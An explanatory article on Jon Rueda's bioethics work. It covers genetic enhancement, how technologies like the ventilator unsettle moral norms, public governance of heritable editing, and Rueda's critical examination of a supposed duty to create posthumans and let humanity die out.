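# Jon Rueda on genetic enhancement, moral change and posthuman successors

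## Genetic enhancement and technologies that change morality

Genetic enhancement is the deliberate use of genetic means to improve a person's traits, capabilities or well-being beyond treating disease. Philosophers have debated it for decades, mostly asking whether parents may choose their children's genes and who would benefit if they did. The Spanish philosopher Jon Rueda asks the less common question of whether people who could make such choices would keep their current beliefs about parenthood, fairness and equality. In separate work, he asks whether humanity ought to create a better species and let itself die out.

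Jon Rueda took a doctorate at the University of Granada, held a postdoctoral post at the University of the Basque Country, and is now a fellow of the Spanish National Research Council, according to the Ethox Centre's *Jon Rueda*, a page about a research visit to Oxford in April and May 2026. Rueda's early paper on a successor species, *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, appeared in *Bioethics*, online in September 2022 and in print in 2024. Rueda, Pugh and Savulescu's *The morally disruptive future of reprogenetic enhancement technologies* appeared in *Trends in Biotechnology*, online in 2022 and in print in 2023. Jonathan Pugh works on practical ethics at Oxford, and Julian Savulescu, of Singapore and Oxford, is among the best-known defenders of genetic selection. Rueda's Granada dissertation also dealt with the moral effects of genetic enhancement,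 as does Rueda's book *Genetic Enhancement and Technomoral Change*, which Routledge published in October 2025. "Technomoral change" means change in moral beliefs, norms or values that technology brings about.

### What counts as enhancement

Rueda, in *The global governance of genetic enhancement technologies* (2024), defines human genetic enhancement as "the use of emerging technologies for improving non-pathological traits with a genetic contribution". These traits may be cognitive, cosmetic, athletic, emotional or moral, or may concern immunity or lifespan. Other philosophers define enhancement as beneficial. John Harris counts anything that makes a change for the better, while Savulescu, Anders Sandberg and Guy Kahane count an intervention only if it raises the recipient's well-being. Under the second definition, a change that doesn't help the recipient isn't an enhancement, so it makes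 little sense to ask whether an enhancement is good for that person. Under Rueda's definition, the question does make sense, because a genetic change could improve someone's memory and still make their life worse. Rueda also points out that a change in moral dispositions might mainly benefit other people.

Treatment addresses a disease or disorder, while enhancement improves a healthy person. A stimulant is treatment for a patient with attention deficit disorder and enhancement for a healthy student who wants to concentrate longer. The line is less clear in genetics. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, twin girls known as Lulu and Nana. He had disabled a gene called CCR5 in the embryos to prevent the father from passing on HIV. Scientists and ethicists condemned the experiment for its high risks, slight clinical benefit, deception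 and violation of informed consent. The edit corrected no genetic disease, and Rueda Etxebarria (the fuller form of the surname) allows that resistance to HIV may count as an enhancement of immunity.

Genetic interventions also differ in whether their effects can be inherited. A somatic intervention alters body cells, and its effects end with the person who receives it. A germline intervention alters eggs, sperm or an early embryo, so the person's children can inherit the change. Casgevy, the first approved cell therapy based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, is a somatic treatment. Rueda and co-authors gave its price as $2.2 million per patient in a 2024 article. Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, a treaty on human rights and biomedicine in force since 1999, forbids heritable enhancement in much of Europe. Rueda Etxebarria counts 29 parties to the treaty.

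Critics worry about heritable modifications because they would outlast the parental tastes that motivated them. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama compared genetic modification to giving a child a tattoo that she can never remove and must hand down to all her descendants. Rueda (2021) gives several replies in *From Self-Determination to Offspring-Determination*. Lawmakers could forbid the choice of fashionable traits, such as looks, and allow traits that people in any period would want. Permanence is also not bad in itself, since nobody would regret the irreversible removal of Tay-Sachs disease, a devastating inherited disorder. Finally, a later germline edit could undo an earlier one. This reply is weaker than the others because the later edit would spare the carrier's children but not the carrier, who would need somatic gene therapy or another technique that Rueda admits is more speculative.

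### How parents' choices could widen

Reprogenetic technologies combine assisted reproduction with the selection or alteration of the offspring's genes. Rueda introduces them through an invented couple, Thomas and Hannah. Thomas practised the violin for years but never got beyond amateur level, and Hannah competed as an athlete in regional events before giving up. As far as they know, both are fertile, but they go to a clinic because they want their children to have the talents they lacked.

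The clinic would begin with in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Doctors collect eggs, fertilise them with sperm in the laboratory and transfer one or more embryos to the uterus within six days. Since the 1990s they have also been able to remove one or more cells from an embryo and test the DNA, so parents can see the results before doctors transfer an embryo. In 2021 Rueda wrote that this test could detect about 200 conditions, as well as chromosomal abnormalities and sex. Musical talent was not among them. Such traits depend on many genes, sometimes hundreds, and on the environment. For these traits, a test could offer at most a polygenic score, which combines the small effects of many genes into an estimated probability. Rueda thought selection for complex traits was still distant, though studies of whole genomes might bring it closer.

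Even an excellent test would leave Thomas and Hannah with little to choose from, since Rueda says an IVF procedure normally yields around four embryos. In vitro gametogenesis, the making of eggs and sperm from other cells, could increase that number enormously. A laboratory would turn an adult body cell into a stem cell and then into an egg or a sperm. Women would no longer have to undergo hormonal stimulation and egg retrieval. Same-sex couples, women past the menopause and single people could have genetically related children.

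If the scores of a couple's embryos for some trait follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring of four embryos will be, on average, about one standard deviation above their mean, the highest of a hundred about two and a half, and the highest of a thousand a little over three. Going from four embryos to a hundred therefore increases the gain in score about two and a half times. The gain in the trait itself would be smaller, because the score predicts the trait imperfectly.

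Selection is also limited, however many embryos there are, because every embryo is a combination of genes that the parents already carry. Gene editing would remove this limit. CRISPR-Cas9 cuts DNA at a chosen place, which allows scientists to delete or replace a gene or insert a new one. They could edit eggs or sperm before fertilisation, the embryo before implantation, or some of the body's cells after birth. In principle they could also change many genes at once, as a trait like musical ability would require. So laboratory-made eggs would supply the embryos, tests would rank them, and editing would give the best one genes that neither parent carries.

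Most of this was some way off when Rueda described it. In 2021, making human eggs and sperm from other cells was still experimental, as was editing embryos. Researchers had found that edited embryos could have unintended changes elsewhere in the genome and mosaicism, in which only some of an embryo's cells carry the edit. In 2024, Rueda Etxebarria still placed the use of CRISPR for enhancement in the future.

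Rueda and colleagues expect that if these techniques become safe and effective, they will also attract people who have no fertility problem and no known genetic disease to avoid passing on. They cite predictions, including one by the legal scholar Henry Greely in *The End of Sex*, that assisted reproduction will largely replace sex as the way to have children. They also grant that scientists may never be able to enhance some complex and behavioural traits, in which case Thomas and Hannah would have a healthier child but not a violinist.

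### Procreative beneficence

In 2001 Savulescu proposed the principle of procreative beneficence, which holds that people who are going to have a child ought to choose, of the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. This is a claim about moral duty and does not by itself settle what the law should require. The principle applies to other traits as well as disease. If a test could show that one of a couple's healthy embryos would probably have a better memory, and a better memory makes for a better life, then the couple has the same kind of reason to choose that embryo as they have to avoid Tay-Sachs. The argument therefore depends on whether genetic tests can predict memory and whether a better memory makes a life go better.

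Rueda specifies that the duty applies only to people who are going to have a child anyway. A couple who want no children do nothing wrong by staying childless, however good their child's life might have been. Without this condition, the principle would become a duty to reproduce, which is far harder to accept. The condition comes up again when Rueda extends the principle from couples to humanity as a whole and asks whether there is a duty to create posthumans.

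"Beneficence" suggests that somebody benefits, but when parents select an embryo, it is not obvious who does. A couple who implant one embryo instead of another bring a different child into existence, without improving the life of the child they passed over. Editing looks more like ordinary parental care, because the same embryo develops with a changed gene. The principle still covers selection, because it compares the lives that parents could bring about and does not require that any one child gain.

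Parents might also aim at things other than their child's well-being. In 2013, Thomas Douglas and Katrien Devolder proposed a principle of procreative altruism, under which parents have reason to choose a child who is better disposed to help others. The two principles can favor different choices, since an unusually compassionate person may take on burdens that a more selfish one would avoid. Rueda and colleagues mention both as examples of the moral beliefs that might guide future parents, without choosing between them.

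### The ventilator and the idea of moral disruption

Nobody yet knows how parents with such powers would come to think about right and wrong. But medical inventions have unsettled moral beliefs before, and the historian of medicine Robert Baker coined the term "morally disruptive technology" for them. Business writers had long studied disruptive innovations, which overturn existing products and markets, and Baker extended the idea to morality. In *Disruptive Innovation and Moral Uncertainty*, the philosopher Philip Nickel (2020) quotes Baker's definition of morally disruptive innovations as those that "undermine established moral norms or ethical codes". Nickel takes this to mean that the old norms give way before new ones have clearly emerged, and for a time people do not know what they ought to do.

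Baker's main example is the mechanical ventilator, which pumps air for patients who cannot breathe unaided. Early versions, such as the iron lung, gave temporary help. As doctors learned more about the lungs, they could automate the pump and run it for longer, and by the 1960s they could keep some people with severe brain injuries alive indefinitely. Physicians in New York swore to do everything in their power for the benefit of the sick, which they understood as a duty to preserve life. This oath had worked well enough when patients with little or no brain function soon died. Now such a patient's heart could keep beating with no prospect of the patient waking, and neither the doctors nor the family knew how to treat someone in that state. They did not know whether the patient was alive, whether switching off the machine would be killing or would allow a death that had in effect already happened,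 or whether it was time to mourn.

Organ transplantation made the uncertainty about these patients' moral status more pressing, because the ventilator kept their organs in good condition and those organs could now save other people's lives. Doctors and families had to ask whether to treat such a body like any other patient or whether they might take its organs for somebody else. The uncertainty eased over time as doctors came to accept brain death as a way to determine death. Most people now think it permissible to withdraw ventilation from someone who will never regain brain function and, with the family's permission, to use the organs for transplantation.

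Nickel considers the view that the period of confusion was itself bad, because people who do not know their obligations cannot reliably act well or hold others to account. But the new practices have saved many lives, so it seems odd to call the loosening of the old norm a setback, and a serious, careful doctor in 1965 ought to have felt some doubt. Nickel sets out a second version of the view that makes exceptions for both points, and does not choose between the versions. The first exception is hard to apply during a disruption, since nobody can yet tell whether the change will turn out for the best. Calling enhancement morally disruptive therefore does not settle whether the disruption would be good or bad.

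Moral changes also differ in depth. Rueda and colleagues use a three-degree scale from Baker's later work: moral drift, moral reform and moral revolution. According to Nickel, that later work relies on the idea of a paradigm shift from the philosopher and historian Thomas Kuhn, who described how scientists abandon one whole framework for another. Baker's later work emphasizes the dissidents who break with an accepted view more than the uncertainty of everyone else.

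Rueda and colleagues use the ventilator to argue that bioethicists' usual method, applying present moral theories to a coming technology, is incomplete if the technology can alter the values used to judge it. They go on to predict changes in how people think about reproductive choice, justice and equal standing. The ventilator is good evidence that a medical device can unsettle a norm as old as the duty to preserve life, but it is much weaker evidence about enhancement. Baker described the ventilator's effects decades after hospitals had adopted it, whereas the predictions about enhancement concern techniques that hardly anyone has used.

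Critics have concluded, more harshly, that ethicists who study such distant prospects waste effort that present problems need more. Rueda (2023), in *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics*, replies that a problem's importance depends on its size and severity, not on when it arises, and that early analysis can still influence how a technology develops. Rueda concedes that other problems probably deserve higher priority, but concludes only that ethicists should spend less time on enhancement, rather than none. Rueda also recommends that, for practical questions, they rely less on thought experiments and more on anticipatory ethics, which combines moral analysis with scientific evidence and systematic study of several possible futures.

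## How enhancement could change views of choice, justice and equality

Any forecast of moral change combines a guess about what people will do with a technology and a guess about how that will change their values. Rueda and colleagues list these guesses separately for reproductive choice, justice and equal standing. The first guess can be right even if the second is wrong. For example, a clinic might offer Thomas and Hannah a thousand embryos without anyone coming to think they ought to pick the best one.

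### Choice and responsibility

The factual prediction about choice is that assisted reproduction will spread to healthy couples. The moral prediction is that parents will come to feel entitled to control their children's traits. Many people already think they are entitled to decide whether, when and with whom to have children, and future parents might think the same about what kind of child to have.

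Something similar happened after the first IVF birth in 1978. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink, 2025) describes how John Robertson and other scholars defended the new options as part of a moral right to reproductive autonomy. Several countries now protect this autonomy in law, though its scope remains contested.

More freedom would also give parents more responsibility. Most parents already feel responsible for encouraging good traits in their children after birth. If they could also improve those traits before birth, Rueda and colleagues argue, others might blame them for not doing so, much as people now blame parents who neglect a child's upbringing. The argument depends on treating a failure to act as seriously as an act. Consequentialists, who judge conduct by its results, do this, but many other people don't. Suppose Thomas and Hannah's neighbours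 conceive a child through sex, and the child has a poor memory that editing would have improved. A consequentialist could hold the neighbours responsible, and sex would then become a morally questionable way to have a child.

The comparison with neglect works better for editing than for selection, because a child whose parents could have selected a different embryo can hardly complain of neglect. The comparison also leaves out the heavy burden that collecting eggs for IVF places on women, whereas parents can read to a child without any medical procedure.

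### Would the child be less free?

Parents' freedom might limit the child's. In the article about Thomas and Hannah, Rueda examines several versions of this worry and rejects them all. One comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued in *The Future of Human Nature* that a child who learns that her parents had her enhanced will see herself as something made and no longer as the sole author of her life. Habermas made an exception for treatment, because one can presume a future child would consent.

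Rueda replies that people already influence children before birth, for instance through a pregnant woman's diet. Treatment can also change a person's identity more than enhancement does, as editing an embryo to prevent deafness probably would. And if we may presume consent to treatment, we may also presume consent to traits that help a person to be autonomous. This last reply is convincing for a better memory but less so for athletic talent, which a daughter might reasonably regard as Hannah's project and not her own.

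Michael Sandel, an American political philosopher, worries more about what enhancement does to the parents. He thinks the drive to master the mystery of birth makes them less open to the child they happen to get. Rueda agrees that overambitious parenting can harm children, but sees no reason why enhancement must involve it. Strictly respecting whatever birth brings would also count against preventing congenital disease.

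Rueda finds the objection from parental expectations the most powerful. Thomas and Hannah's daughter might become one of the best swimmers of her age in the country, then want to give up the sport and study art. The more her parents paid for her talent, the more pressure she may feel to use it. Rueda answers that parents already exert such pressure, for example when they pay for an expensive business school so that a child can take over the family firm. Enhancement would differ at most in degree, and how strongly it would affect children is an empirical question. Genetic counsellors could reduce the pressure by explaining that the clinic offers a predisposition and cannot promise a champion. But a difference in degree can matter a good deal to the child. If pressure does grow with spending, expensive enhancement would add to it, and the fact that parents already exert such pressure doesn't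 show that the problem is small.

Rueda also argues that enhancement could make children freer. Some traits, such as a good memory, self-discipline and patience, help with almost any plan of life, and philosophers call them general purpose means. They leave a child with more options, which fits what the philosopher Joel Feinberg called a child's right to an open future, the right to have options preserved until the child is old enough to choose among them. Rueda also applies Harry Frankfurt's view that free people can act on the desires they want to have. An addict who takes a drug while wishing to be rid of the craving is not free in this sense, so lowering a child's inherited risk of addiction would increase the child's autonomy. Even musical talent adds an option, since the child can decline to play. Rueda leaves the effects on society and the problem of fair access for further work.

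### From bad luck to injustice

Children now inherit a largely random combination of their parents' genes. Rueda and colleagues expect that if deliberate choice replaces chance, people will stop regarding genetic disadvantage as mere bad luck. They use the political theorist Judith Shklar's 1990 distinction between a misfortune, which is an evil over which we have no control, and an injustice, which is one that we have the power and the duty to prevent. A serious inherited disease is a misfortune if nobody could have prevented it, but it starts to look like an injustice if a clinic could have prevented it and the parents couldn't afford the fee. Rueda and colleagues expect the same shift for "a glaring positional genetic disadvantage", which means having much less than other people of something whose value depends on comparison, such as height.

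On this definition, though, technology supplies only the power to prevent a genetic disadvantage, and the duty to prevent it needs a separate argument. That argument is much easier to make for a fatal disease than for short stature. If everyone grew ten centimetres taller, the shortest people would still be the shortest. A society could therefore be able to prevent a genetic disadvantage and still conclude that nobody is entitled to have it prevented.

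Citizens would also have to decide who gets access. They might ban the techniques, leave them to the market or pay for them publicly, as they do with schools. Even equal access might give unequal results, as the Australian researcher Sinead Prince (2023) argues in *Why we can almost guarantee that genetic enhancement will never be fairly distributed*. Genes produce traits only by interacting with an environment, so two children could receive the same edit and end up with unequal abilities. Poverty and childhood adversity can change how genes work, and they also deprive children of the schools and music lessons that would develop a talent.

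Prince also does not think that giving enhancements only to disadvantaged people would solve the problem. Cleverness is of little use to a child who cannot go to school, and making people resilient to racism does not excuse the racism. She wants societies to remove the underlying inequalities first, though she does not call for a ban.

*Understanding genetic justice in the post-enhanced world* (Rueda, 2023) replies to Prince. According to the summary from FiloLab, a research group Rueda belonged to, Rueda sees the interaction between genes and environment as a critical challenge but denies that enhancement must make injustice worse. Rueda thinks enhancement could play a modest part in reducing injustice, provided that people consider the social and natural lotteries together.

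Both could be partly right, as an invented example shows. Suppose a rich child would score 100 on a test and a poor child 90, and an edit adds ten points in a rich home but only four in a poor one. If both children get the edit, both score higher, but the gap between them grows from 10 points to 16. If only the poor child gets it, the gap shrinks to 6. The outcome depends on who gets the edit and on how much the environment matters for the trait, and Prince grants that nobody knows the exact size of the effect. Her claim that unequal environments will always prevent a fair outcome therefore goes beyond her evidence. Her argument about priorities is stronger, because a better home and school would help the poor child with or without an edit.

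### Equal standing

Most people now accept, at least in principle, that all human beings have equal moral standing. Rueda and colleagues think enhancement might weaken this belief if the gap between enhanced and unenhanced people became much wider, though they add that it could also narrow the gap. They urge caution about this prediction because people already differ in many significant ways and still believe that everyone counts equally. Belief in equality can instead inspire people to reduce unjust differences.

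However, the authors note that people have often denied others equal standing because of their race, gender, nationality or sexual orientation. This didn't require a wide gap in ability, so the size of future genetic differences may matter less than how people interpret them.

Gurcan (2024), in *Moral equality and reprogenetic autonomy in the genomic era*, argues that genetic inequalities which people create need not violate moral equality any more than natural ones do. Gurcan applies this argument to embryo selection and somatic enhancement, within certain limits. For instance, parents could not choose traits that cause the child pain or act on a belief that some group is inferior. Gurcan gives good reason to think that a society could permit enhancement and still treat people as equals. Rueda and colleagues, however, are trying to predict whether people would in fact do so. That question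 would be even harder to answer if enhanced people eventually formed a separate, posthuman species.

### New morality or old debates?

De Proost and Segers (2022), in *We need to talk about disruption in bioethics*, object that these technologies may revive older debates in biomedical ethics more than they disrupt the field. The dates of the works that Rueda and colleagues cite partly support this objection. Shklar's distinction dates from 1990, the idea of a move from chance to choice comes from a 2000 book by Allen Buchanan and others, and Habermas and Sandel made their objections in the 2000s.

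*Rethinking techno-moral disruption in bioethics, society, and justice* (2023) responds to De Proost and Segers by distinguishing changes in a society's morality from changes in bioethical principles or concepts. A society could come to blame parents who leave their children's genes to chance, while bioethicists still discussed the matter in terms of autonomy and justice. De Proost and Segers could then be right about bioethics without refuting the prediction about society.

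It may be hard to separate moral change from conceptual change, however. Hopster and colleagues argue that technologies often change morality through concepts. After the ventilator, for example, doctors justified new practices by appeal to the new concept of brain death. They describe, but do not defend, a strong version of this view, on which every moral change requires a new or altered concept. They find a more moderate version plausible, on which moral change always involves moral concepts but sometimes just applies existing ones to new cases. Familiar concepts can also hold change back. On the moderate version, both sides could be right, since people could use the old concept of parental responsibility to reach a new verdict on sex.

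De Proost and Segers themselves allow that technology can challenge ethical principles. In *Revisiting the ought implies can dictum in light of disruptive medical innovation*, they consider whether consumer genetic tests and wearable devices give reason to rethink the principle that people can have a duty only if they are able to fulfil it.

The remaining dispute is partly about the word "disruptive". Baker's term, as Nickel explains it, implies a period of moral confusion like the one that followed the ventilator. But many participants in the enhancement debate already hold firm and opposite views. Real choices might unsettle those views, but they have not done so yet. Rueda and colleagues accept that some of the changes may never occur, but still conclude that enhancement "is a morally disruptive innovation". Their evidence supports the weaker claim that it could become one.

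### The anticipatory gap

In *Anticipatory gaps challenge the public governance of heritable human genome editing*, Rueda, Segers and five colleagues (2024) examine what uncertain moral change means for policy. They define an anticipatory gap as a possible mismatch between present and future public moral views of the same technology. Heritable enhancement could take decades or even centuries to become safe and effective, so most of the people who would live with it do not exist yet and cannot be consulted. Governments and researchers can only ask the present public. In one social media survey with respondents from 185 countries, most supported gene editing for therapy and most rejected it for enhancing offspring. These current views may differ both from the views people ought to hold and from those future generations will hold.

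The authors identify four factors behind the gap. Moral views change between generations, sometimes because of technology, as when the contraceptive pill separated sex from reproduction. Practices also become more acceptable as they become normal. People at first resisted both IVF and the genetic testing of embryos. People disagree within and between countries, and early adopters can set a trend that others follow. People also tend to prefer the status quo, which makes them slower to imagine moral change but does not make that change more likely. Rueda has separately surveyed the value changes that reproductive and genetic technologies have brought about, and urges bioethicists to study future ones too.

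### An experiment on normality

In *Normality and the treatment-enhancement distinction*, Martín, Rueda and two colleagues (2023) tested whether people approve of enhancement more when it is common. They wrote six pairs of cases about memory, attention, muscle growth, height, mood and facial symmetry. In each pair, a patient used an intervention as treatment and a healthy person used it as enhancement. In one case Mary, a healthy 44-year-old researcher, takes a fictional drug called Biaxonadil, described as completely safe, because she wants a promotion and needs to concentrate better. Each participant read one case and answered six questions, on scales from 0 to 10, about the person's choice and about whether a government adviser should approve the intervention. The researchers averaged the answers into one approval score.

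The first experiment used a sample of Spanish adults recruited to be nationally representative. Of 507 people who responded, 347 passed the comprehension and attention checks. The researchers varied how many potential users could get the intervention, from 10–20% to 80–90%. Average approval was 7.80 for treatment and 5.81 for enhancement. Wider access did not significantly raise approval of either, contrary to the researchers' registered prediction. It did lead participants to expect that more people would use the intervention. Participants who expected more use also approved more of enhancement, but this correlation does not show that the expectation raised their approval.

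In the second experiment, with 501 Spanish speakers recruited online, the researchers therefore varied how many people actually used the intervention. This time, approval of enhancement rose with use, but approval of treatment did not. Approval of enhancement was roughly 0.8 points higher when about half the target group used it than when use was rare, and use by a large majority raised it no further. Overall, participants still rated enhancement well below treatment, at 6.91 against 8.35.

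So normality has a small effect on moral judgment, at least among Spanish speakers reading short stories. That is far from showing that a society's morality would change over generations. The stories were also about adults who chose for themselves, and none involved editing an embryo. A child cannot easily get rid of an edited gene, whereas Mary can stop taking Biaxonadil. That difference could matter, because participants in the survey behind *Enhancing Soldiers for Future Warfare* were more likely to judge a procedure ethical if it was reversible.

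### Making rules that can change

Rueda and colleagues recommend that governments review their rules periodically rather than be paralysed by uncertainty. A law could include a sunset clause, which makes it expire unless legislators renew it, so that a temporary moratorium does not become a permanent ban. In 2019, scientists proposed a five-year worldwide moratorium on using heritable editing to start pregnancies, and critics have raised the concern that it could become permanent. Rueda Etxebarria discusses their objections but still thinks that enhancement must be governed globally, because couples could travel to permissive countries and heritable changes could eventually alter the whole species.

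The authors also advise governments to prepare for several possible futures, with help from experts and the public. They want policymakers to consider how the effects would differ between populations and to give a voice to groups that might suffer later. Their remaining recommendation concerns technological lock-in, which occurs when a society cannot easily give up a technology that it no longer values in the same way. Petrol cars are an example. As more people bought them, manufacturers had more reason to improve them, which attracted more buyers. They are now hard to abandon, even for people who care about the climate. Germline editing could follow the same course. If it worked well, parents who refused it might disadvantage their children and face stigma, so more parents would use it.

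The authors take no position on whether governments should allow heritable editing, for treatment or for enhancement, and they do not claim that right and wrong vary from one generation to the next. Neither present disapproval nor future approval would prove whether editing is right. Support could also rise or fall as people learn how safe, effective and accessible the techniques are. The practical advice is to guard against both a ban that nobody can lift, by using a sunset clause, and a practice that nobody can stop, by paying attention to lock-in. Lock-in also makes future approval harder to interpret. If people approve of enhancement partly because it is common, a generation that grew up among edited children might endorse editing even if it had not made their lives better.

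## The case for a posthuman successor species

In the paper on human extinction, Rueda builds a case for replacing humanity with a better species in order to test it, and ultimately rejects it. Rueda draws much of the case from philosophers who favour enhancement. Savulescu, for example, wrote that posthumans could have better and longer lives than ours, and that we might have reason to create such lives "rather than continue the human line". Rueda turns remarks like this into an explicit duty and asks how demanding it would be.

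### How a new species could arise

Biologists disagree about what a species is, so Rueda uses three features that most definitions share: common ancestry, similar genomes and the potential to interbreed. A species becomes extinct when its last member dies.

The words "transhuman" and "posthuman" come from transhumanism, a movement to improve the human species through technology. A transhuman is a transitional being, still close to the human species but superior to present people in mental, physical and emotional abilities, health and lifespan. A posthuman exceeds present people by much more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a leading transhumanist, describes posthumans in *Human Genetic Enhancements* as beings with "vastly greater capacities than present human beings have". Elsewhere, he imagines them as far happier than humans and largely free of ageing and disease. Some cultural theorists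 say that people are already posthuman, but Rueda uses the word only for members of a successor species.

Germline edits could accumulate over many generations. Scientists might also insert genes from other animals to give people physical abilities that no human has. Humans and posthumans would become separate species once they were reproductively isolated, meaning they could no longer have viable children together. Rueda expects this to take a very long time and does not estimate how many edits it would need.

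Kornienko (2025) objects in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature* that Rueda never shows that such a transition is possible. Any two living people differ in about 3 million letters of DNA, or one in every thousand. A human and a Neanderthal would differ in about three per thousand, yet the two groups interbred, and people outside Africa still carry Neanderthal DNA. Even if two per thousand were enough for a new species, enhancement would have to produce about 6 million differences, which Kornienko thinks very unlikely. Kornienko concludes that a separate species would require strict control over who reproduces with whom.

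The number of differences is only a rough guide, since a few changes that prevented viable offspring would matter more than millions that did not. The point about control is stronger, because without it enhanced and unenhanced people could keep having children together. Rueda's scenario partly avoids this objection because humanity would be pursuing a new species on purpose, but the programme might then need more control than most defenders of reproductive choice would accept. Or the whole population might change together, until people's distant descendants were no longer human. Kornienko doubts that editing could fundamentally alter human nature without similar control.

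### The premises and the principle

If a posthuman species is possible, the argument for creating it runs as follows:

1. Genetic enhancement can benefit people by making their lives healthier, longer and happier.
2. People have a duty of beneficence, which means a duty to promote the good of others.
3. Parents ought to choose the child they expect to have the best life, and humanity ought to choose its successors in the same way.
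4. Posthuman lives could be better than human lives.
5. Humanity should therefore aim to create posthumans.

Rueda calls the resulting duty the Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity. It requires people to direct the enhancement of humans and transhumans towards "a posthuman existence that is substantially more valuable than its predecessors". Posthumans can enjoy their better lives only if they exist, so a programme that stopped at transhumans would not fulfil the duty.

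The claim that posthumans would have better lives seems almost true by definition if posthumans are blissful, as Bostrom imagines them, but it is an open question whether genetic enhancement would produce such beings. If posthumans are only beings with much greater capacities, they might be no happier than humans. *Post humanity as an objective good* argues that greater capacities have no necessary connection with greater well-being. Some capacities, like height, are valuable mainly as an advantage over other people, and that advantage would disappear in a species whose members all had them.

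### From a parent's duty to humanity's

Procreative beneficence applies only if there will be offspring anyway. Rueda thinks humanity meets this condition because most people want it to have descendants. The exceptions are antinatalists, who think it wrong to have children, and moral nihilists, who deny that anything is right or wrong. No couple could carry out such a large duty, so it would fall on humanity collectively. Rueda compares it with the duties to combat climate change and to prevent existential risks, which also require people to coordinate worldwide.

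These comparisons show at most that humanity can have duties, not that it has this one. People ought to limit climate change because they are causing it and it harms others. It is much less clear that anyone is harmed if posthumans never exist.

Parents such as Thomas and Hannah, the couple at the fertility clinic, also face a different choice, because none of the children they could have now would be posthuman. If every generation of parents chose the best child available to them, posthumans might eventually appear without anyone aiming to create them. Aiming to create them could even conflict with procreative beneficence, for example if an edit were a necessary step towards a posthuman genome but gave the first children who carried it worse lives. Thomas and Hannah would then have reason to refuse the edit for their child's sake, while Rueda's principle would give humanity a reason to want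 them to accept it.

The parents' duty is also not very strong. In *Understanding procreative beneficence*, Savulescu and Kahane deny that it is absolute and compare its force to that of the claim that you should give your child the best education. They allow that it competes with other considerations, such as distributive justice and reproductive liberty. A duty of that strength could hardly require a species to bring about its own end. In *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, Sparrow (2007) accuses Savulescu of confusing reasons with obligations. If Sparrow is right, applying the parents' case to humanity would give us at most a reason to create posthumans.

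*A not so new eugenics* gives some support to Rueda's view that the case for enhancement has drastic implications. It argues that if people were obliged to enhance future human beings, the implications would be much more radical than Harris or Savulescu admit. But Rueda needs a more demanding moral theory than procreative beneficence to extend this argument to human extinction.

### A duty of self-extinction

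That theory is a strict form of utilitarianism, on which people ought to bring about as much well-being as possible, whoever enjoys it. A strict utilitarian must not favour humans merely for being human. On this view, if posthumans would have better lives, we should prefer them as descendants, even if that meant the end of the human line. Rueda holds that someone who accepts utilitarianism would find this conclusion hard to avoid, without assuming that utilitarianism is correct.

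Longtermism makes the possible gain much larger. If humanity avoids early extinction, its descendants could exist for millions or even billions of years, and any difference in welfare would be repeated in each generation. Rueda supposes that a posthuman life has twice the average welfare of a human life. A posthuman future could then contain more well-being than a human one, even with fewer people.

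To illustrate with invented population figures, suppose that each generation of humans would number 10 billion, with an average welfare of 1. If a billion lives at a welfare of 1 count as one unit, each generation would yield 10 units. If 6 billion posthumans lived instead, with an average welfare of 2, each generation would yield 12. Over a thousand generations, the posthuman future would yield 2,000 more units than the human one.

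However, if both populations coexisted, they would yield 22 units per generation. A utilitarian who wants the largest total should prefer that to either population alone, so the figures support replacement only if the two populations cannot coexist.

Humans and posthumans might be unable to coexist if they needed the same scarce resources. Suppose each posthuman had twice the wellbeing of a human, and the Earth could support 10 billion humans, 6 billion posthumans, or a proportional mix. Five billion humans and 3 billion posthumans would have 11 units of wellbeing in total, while 6 billion posthumans alone would have 12. But if 10 billion humans could live alongside 2 billion posthumans, the total would be 14, and replacing the humans would lower it. The case for self-extinction therefore depends on how severely the two species would compete, as well as on how well posthumans would live.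 Rueda discusses the social effects of coexistence only later, as an objection to the principle.

The result also depends on counting total rather than average welfare. A utilitarian who cared about the average would prefer posthumans alone, because the average would be 2 without humans and about 1.4 with them. And the result depends on human lives being worth living, which some antinatalists deny. If human welfare were −1, the mixed population would have only 2 units of welfare, compared with 12 for posthumans alone. Rueda points out that an antinatalist could, without contradiction, object to creating humans but welcome posthumans, and cites the philosopher Ole Martin Moen, who has argued that radical enhancement could answer such pessimism about human life.

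Self-extinction in Rueda's sense need not involve killing anyone. Humanity would sacrifice its own future as a collective agent so that a better species could succeed it. Under the principle this would be a duty, though many people might regard it as a noble act that goes beyond duty.

The bioethicist Vojin Rakić takes a harsher view, arguing that we have a duty to create morally enhanced "postpersons" even if they decide to destroy ordinary persons, because their decision would necessarily be morally superior to our wish to survive. This inference is weak, since someone with better moral judgment than ours could still make a terrible mistake. Rakić's argument also differs from the one Rueda constructs, which relies on the posthumans' well-being rather than their moral authority.

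### Can beings who do not exist have interests?

The name of Rueda's principle invites the objection that posthumans do not exist and so have no interests to serve. Rueda considers a version based on preference utilitarianism, which holds that we should satisfy preferences. In this version, if we have no duty to satisfy the preferences of beings who do not exist yet, we can have no duty to end humanity for their sake. Rueda replies that the principle fits better with classical utilitarianism, which aims at happiness. He appeals to the English philosopher R. M. Hare, who held that a classical utilitarian should count the interest that possible happy people have in existing.

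In *Abortion and the Golden Rule*, Hare (1975) argued for duties to possible people. He extended the Golden Rule, which tells people to treat others as they would like to be treated, by adding that we should do for others what we are glad someone did for us. Most of us are glad that our parents conceived us and did not end the pregnancy, so Hare concluded that, other things being equal, we should bring into existence other people who would be glad to be alive. He applied the same reasoning to a kitten embryo given a wonder drug that would turn it into a creature just like us. Other things being equal, he thought, it would be wrong to abort that embryo.

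Hare anticipates the objection that we cannot have duties to merely possible people. He asks us to imagine that we behave so badly that the next generation is only half the size it would have been, for example by releasing radioactive material that makes people sterile. If we can do badly by that generation, he argues, it would be strange if we could escape the charge by behaving even worse and leaving no next generation. Hare concedes that a person who never exists does not suffer, but says that such a person misses enjoyments he could have had. In *Essays on bioethics*, the collection that Rueda cites, Hare (1993) also maintains that we can harm possible people by preventing them from becoming actual.

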